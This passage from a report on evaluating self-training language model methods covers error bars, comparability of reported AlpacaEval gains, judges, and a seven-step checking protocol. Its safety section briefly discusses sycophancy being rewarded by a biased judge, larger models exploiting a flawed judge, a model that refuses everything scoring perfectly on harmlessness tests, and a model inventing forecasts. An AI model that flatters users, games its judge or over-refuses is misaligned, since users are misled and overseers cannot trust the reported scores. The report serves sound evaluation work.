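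$$\frac{\sqrt{80 + 50 - 30^2/500}}{500} = 0.023$$

or 2.3 points. The same gap is now 2.7 standard errors from zero. This is why *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing models question by question.

**Repeated answers.** Answers to the same prompt tend to be correlated, so five answers to each of 500 prompts provide less information than 2,500 independent results. Suppose that, of the total variance of 0.25, 0.15 comes from differences between prompts and 0.10 from differences between answers to the same prompt. Averaging five answers per prompt reduces only the second part, to 0.02, so the standard error falls from 2.2 points with one answer per prompt to 1.8. Treating all 2,500 answers as independent would understate it at 1.0. A clustered standard error avoids this mistake by treating the answers to each prompt as a group.

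Such mistakes are common. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for these calculations, reports that clustered standard errors can be more than three times as large as the usual ones, and that two tests of one model can differ by more than the published gap between two models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical standard errors are 40 to 60% too small, so the correct ones are 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

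**Repeated training.** Testing on more prompts and answers measures one trained model more precisely, but it doesn't show whether the method would work as well with a different random seed. If scores have a standard deviation of 2 points across training runs and a study trains each model once, the difference between two methods has a standard error of 2.8 points from this variation alone. With three runs of each method, it falls to 1.6.

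Bansal and colleagues averaged results from three training runs at three sampling temperatures, all on the same 500 prompts. With only one run of each model and different prompts for each, JPO's lead over DPO would have a standard error of about 2.9 points on summaries and 2.8 on dialogue, which would make the leads of 5.2 and 3.3 points inconclusive. The averaging and shared prompts should make the actual errors smaller, but the published win rates have no error bars.

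On AlpacaEval, SAPO with Llama and ORPO scored 9.72%, compared with 9.65% for paired data. The 0.07-point gap equals about half a prompt out of 805. If every verdict were a plain win or loss, each score would have a standard error of about 1 point, and the difference between them, treating the scores as independent, would have one of about 1.5 points, so there is no evidence of a difference. SPIN scored 14.85% on the same test, about three standard errors above SAPO, so its lead is much less likely to be due to chance.

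### Reported gains side by side

| Method | Model and starting checkpoint | Test | Judge | Baseline | Baseline score | Method's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN with ORPO | Llama-3-8B, base | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | GPT-4 Turbo | ORPO on paired data | 9.65 | 14.85 |
| SAPO with ORPO | Llama-3-8B, base | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | GPT-4 Turbo | ORPO on paired data | 9.65 | 9.72 |
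| Self-rewarding | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, after SFT on judging data | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | GPT-4 Turbo | Starting checkpoint | 25.47 | 35.49 |
| Meta-Rewarding | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, after SFT on judging data | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | GPT-4 Turbo | Starting checkpoint | 25.47 | 39.44 |
| SAO | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | GPT-4 Turbo | Starting checkpoint | 22.9 | 33.3 |
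| SAO | Gemma-2-9B-it | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | GPT-4 Turbo | Starting checkpoint | 51.1 | 69.2 |
| Self-rewarding | Llama 2 70B, after SFT | AlpacaEval 2.0, plain | GPT-4 Turbo | Starting checkpoint | 9.94 | 20.44 |
| JPO | Mistral-7B, after SFT | 500 Reddit summaries | GPT-3.5-Turbo | DPO | 67.7 | 72.9 |
| SPIN | 7B model, after SFT | Open LLM Leaderboard | Answer keys | Starting checkpoint | 58.14 | 63.16 |

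Only two pairs of rows can be compared directly: SPIN with SAPO, and self-rewarding with Meta-Rewarding on the 8-billion-parameter model. Within each pair, the checkpoint, data and test are the same. SAO's Llama result is roughly comparable with the second pair. All three runs started from the same released model, but the self-rewarding and Meta-Rewarding runs also used judging examples selected partly using human rankings.

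The two SAO rows show how the same method works on different models. The other three rows each report a different kind of score, so their gains can't be ranked. For example, a plain win rate for a 70-billion-parameter model isn't comparable to a length-controlled win rate for an 8-billion-parameter model.

The starting checkpoint often matters more than the method. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 22.9% before any self-training, well above what SPIN and SAPO reached from the base version. The Instruct model was trained with Meta's human labels, so its higher score isn't evidence against those methods, but it makes their absolute scores less useful.

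A model can also improve on some tests but not others. SAO raised Llama's score on AlpacaEval by 10.4 points and on Arena-Hard by 7.5, but left its MT-Bench score unchanged at 7.84. The AlpacaEval gain is far larger than the standard deviation of 1.3 to 1.4 points that Yin and colleagues report for the scores, so it probably reflects a real increase in GPT-4 Turbo's preference for the model's answers.

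### Human evaluations

Human evaluations of trained models exist mainly for earlier methods, such as Constitutional AI, RLAIF, RLCD and, on a very small scale, Self-Rewarding Language Models.

Later studies rely more on other models. The published tests of SAPO and SAO, for example, use language models and answer keys.

Qian's 2026 experiments show why a small human test may be inconclusive. One person judged 24 pairs in one round and 16 in another, enough to detect only a preference of about 85% or more. Qian recommends about 60 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 70%, 100 pairs if the preference is 65%, and 300 if it is 60%. The standard formula gives somewhat lower numbers, about 47, 85 and 194. Detecting a 55% preference would take about 780 pairs.

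Language models are sometimes more sensitive judges than people. Qian's human rater was at most 75% accurate at telling human essays from AI ones, while a language model classified 22 of 24 single texts and all 24 pairs correctly. But a model that can detect a style may not be able to predict which text readers prefer. The judge that labelled Qian's training data also scored the final model, and nobody has confirmed that people would agree with it.

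### Harmlessness, honesty and sycophancy

A higher win rate on ordinary instructions doesn't show that a model is safer. The most direct recent evidence on harmlessness comes from the fidelity study by Zhu and colleagues. The same self-rewarding procedure made an 8-billion-parameter model slightly safer but roughly halved a 3-billion-parameter model's share of safe answers. The assistant that Wen and colleagues trained on ICM's labels scored higher on safety than its counterpart trained on human labels, but safety was measured only with a reward model.

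A harmlessness test also needs harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as asking how to kill mould on a shirt. Without them, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score, which was a weakness of ContraSolver's tests.

TruthfulQA is the usual evidence for honesty. With SAO, Gemma's score rose from 60.15 to 62.76 and Llama's fell from 51.70 to 49.58. The test has 817 questions, so both changes could be due to chance unless a paired analysis shows otherwise. Even a larger gain doesn't show that a model has stopped making things up, because the test measures whether it can choose a true statement from a list. SPIN raised its model's score by 11 points, yet the model still invented economic forecasts.

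Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. The published evaluations of SAPO, SAO and JPO don't measure it, although self-training could easily make it worse. If a judge gives higher marks to answers that confirm the user's view, every round of training rewards agreement. A simple test is to ask each question twice, once neutrally and once with a mistaken opinion added, such as "I'm sure hot water is best for red wine stains," and count how often a correct answer becomes wrong.

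Evidence on larger models is also thin. SAO's tests stopped below 10 billion parameters, and the 70-billion-parameter test of Self-Rewarding Language Models was short and did not measure safety. Constitutional AI, Dromedary, SAMI and ICM also report results at 50 billion parameters or more, but none of them repeatedly trained a model on its own written grades. Larger models tend to judge better, so they might gain more from self-grading, but they might also exploit a flawed judge more effectively. These results don't show which effect is stronger.

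### A protocol for the team

The team with the 8-billion-parameter model could check its result in seven steps:

1. **Choose the main measure first.** Before training, set aside 500 prompts and decide which comparison will count. With ten independent tests and no real change, the chance of at least one falsely significant result is 40%.
2. **Use a demanding baseline.** Give the starting model a good system prompt that asks for useful detail, and compare the trained model with that. If the trained model doesn't win, the prompt was enough.
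3. **Choose an unrelated judge.** It should come from a different model family than the labeller and pass a test on pairs with known answers, such as cold-water and hot-water advice for a wine stain. Run every comparison in both orders and count a disagreement as a tie.
4. **Have people judge 200 pairs.** They shouldn't know which model wrote which answer. This takes ten hours and can detect a preference of about 60%, or somewhat more if there are many ties. The same pairs also show how far the judge agrees with people.
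5. **Look for damage.** Run IFEval and several knowledge tests, and read each score separately.
6. **Test safety directly.** Use 100 harmful requests, 100 harmless ones that sound similar, and 100 factual questions with and without a mistaken opinion. Even if the model handles all 100 harmful requests safely, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3%.
7. **Repeat the training.** Train three times with different seeds, and report the difference from the baseline prompt by prompt, with its standard error.

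If people and the judge disagree, the team should trust the people and read the disputed answers. If the human result is inconclusive, the team has not shown an improvement.
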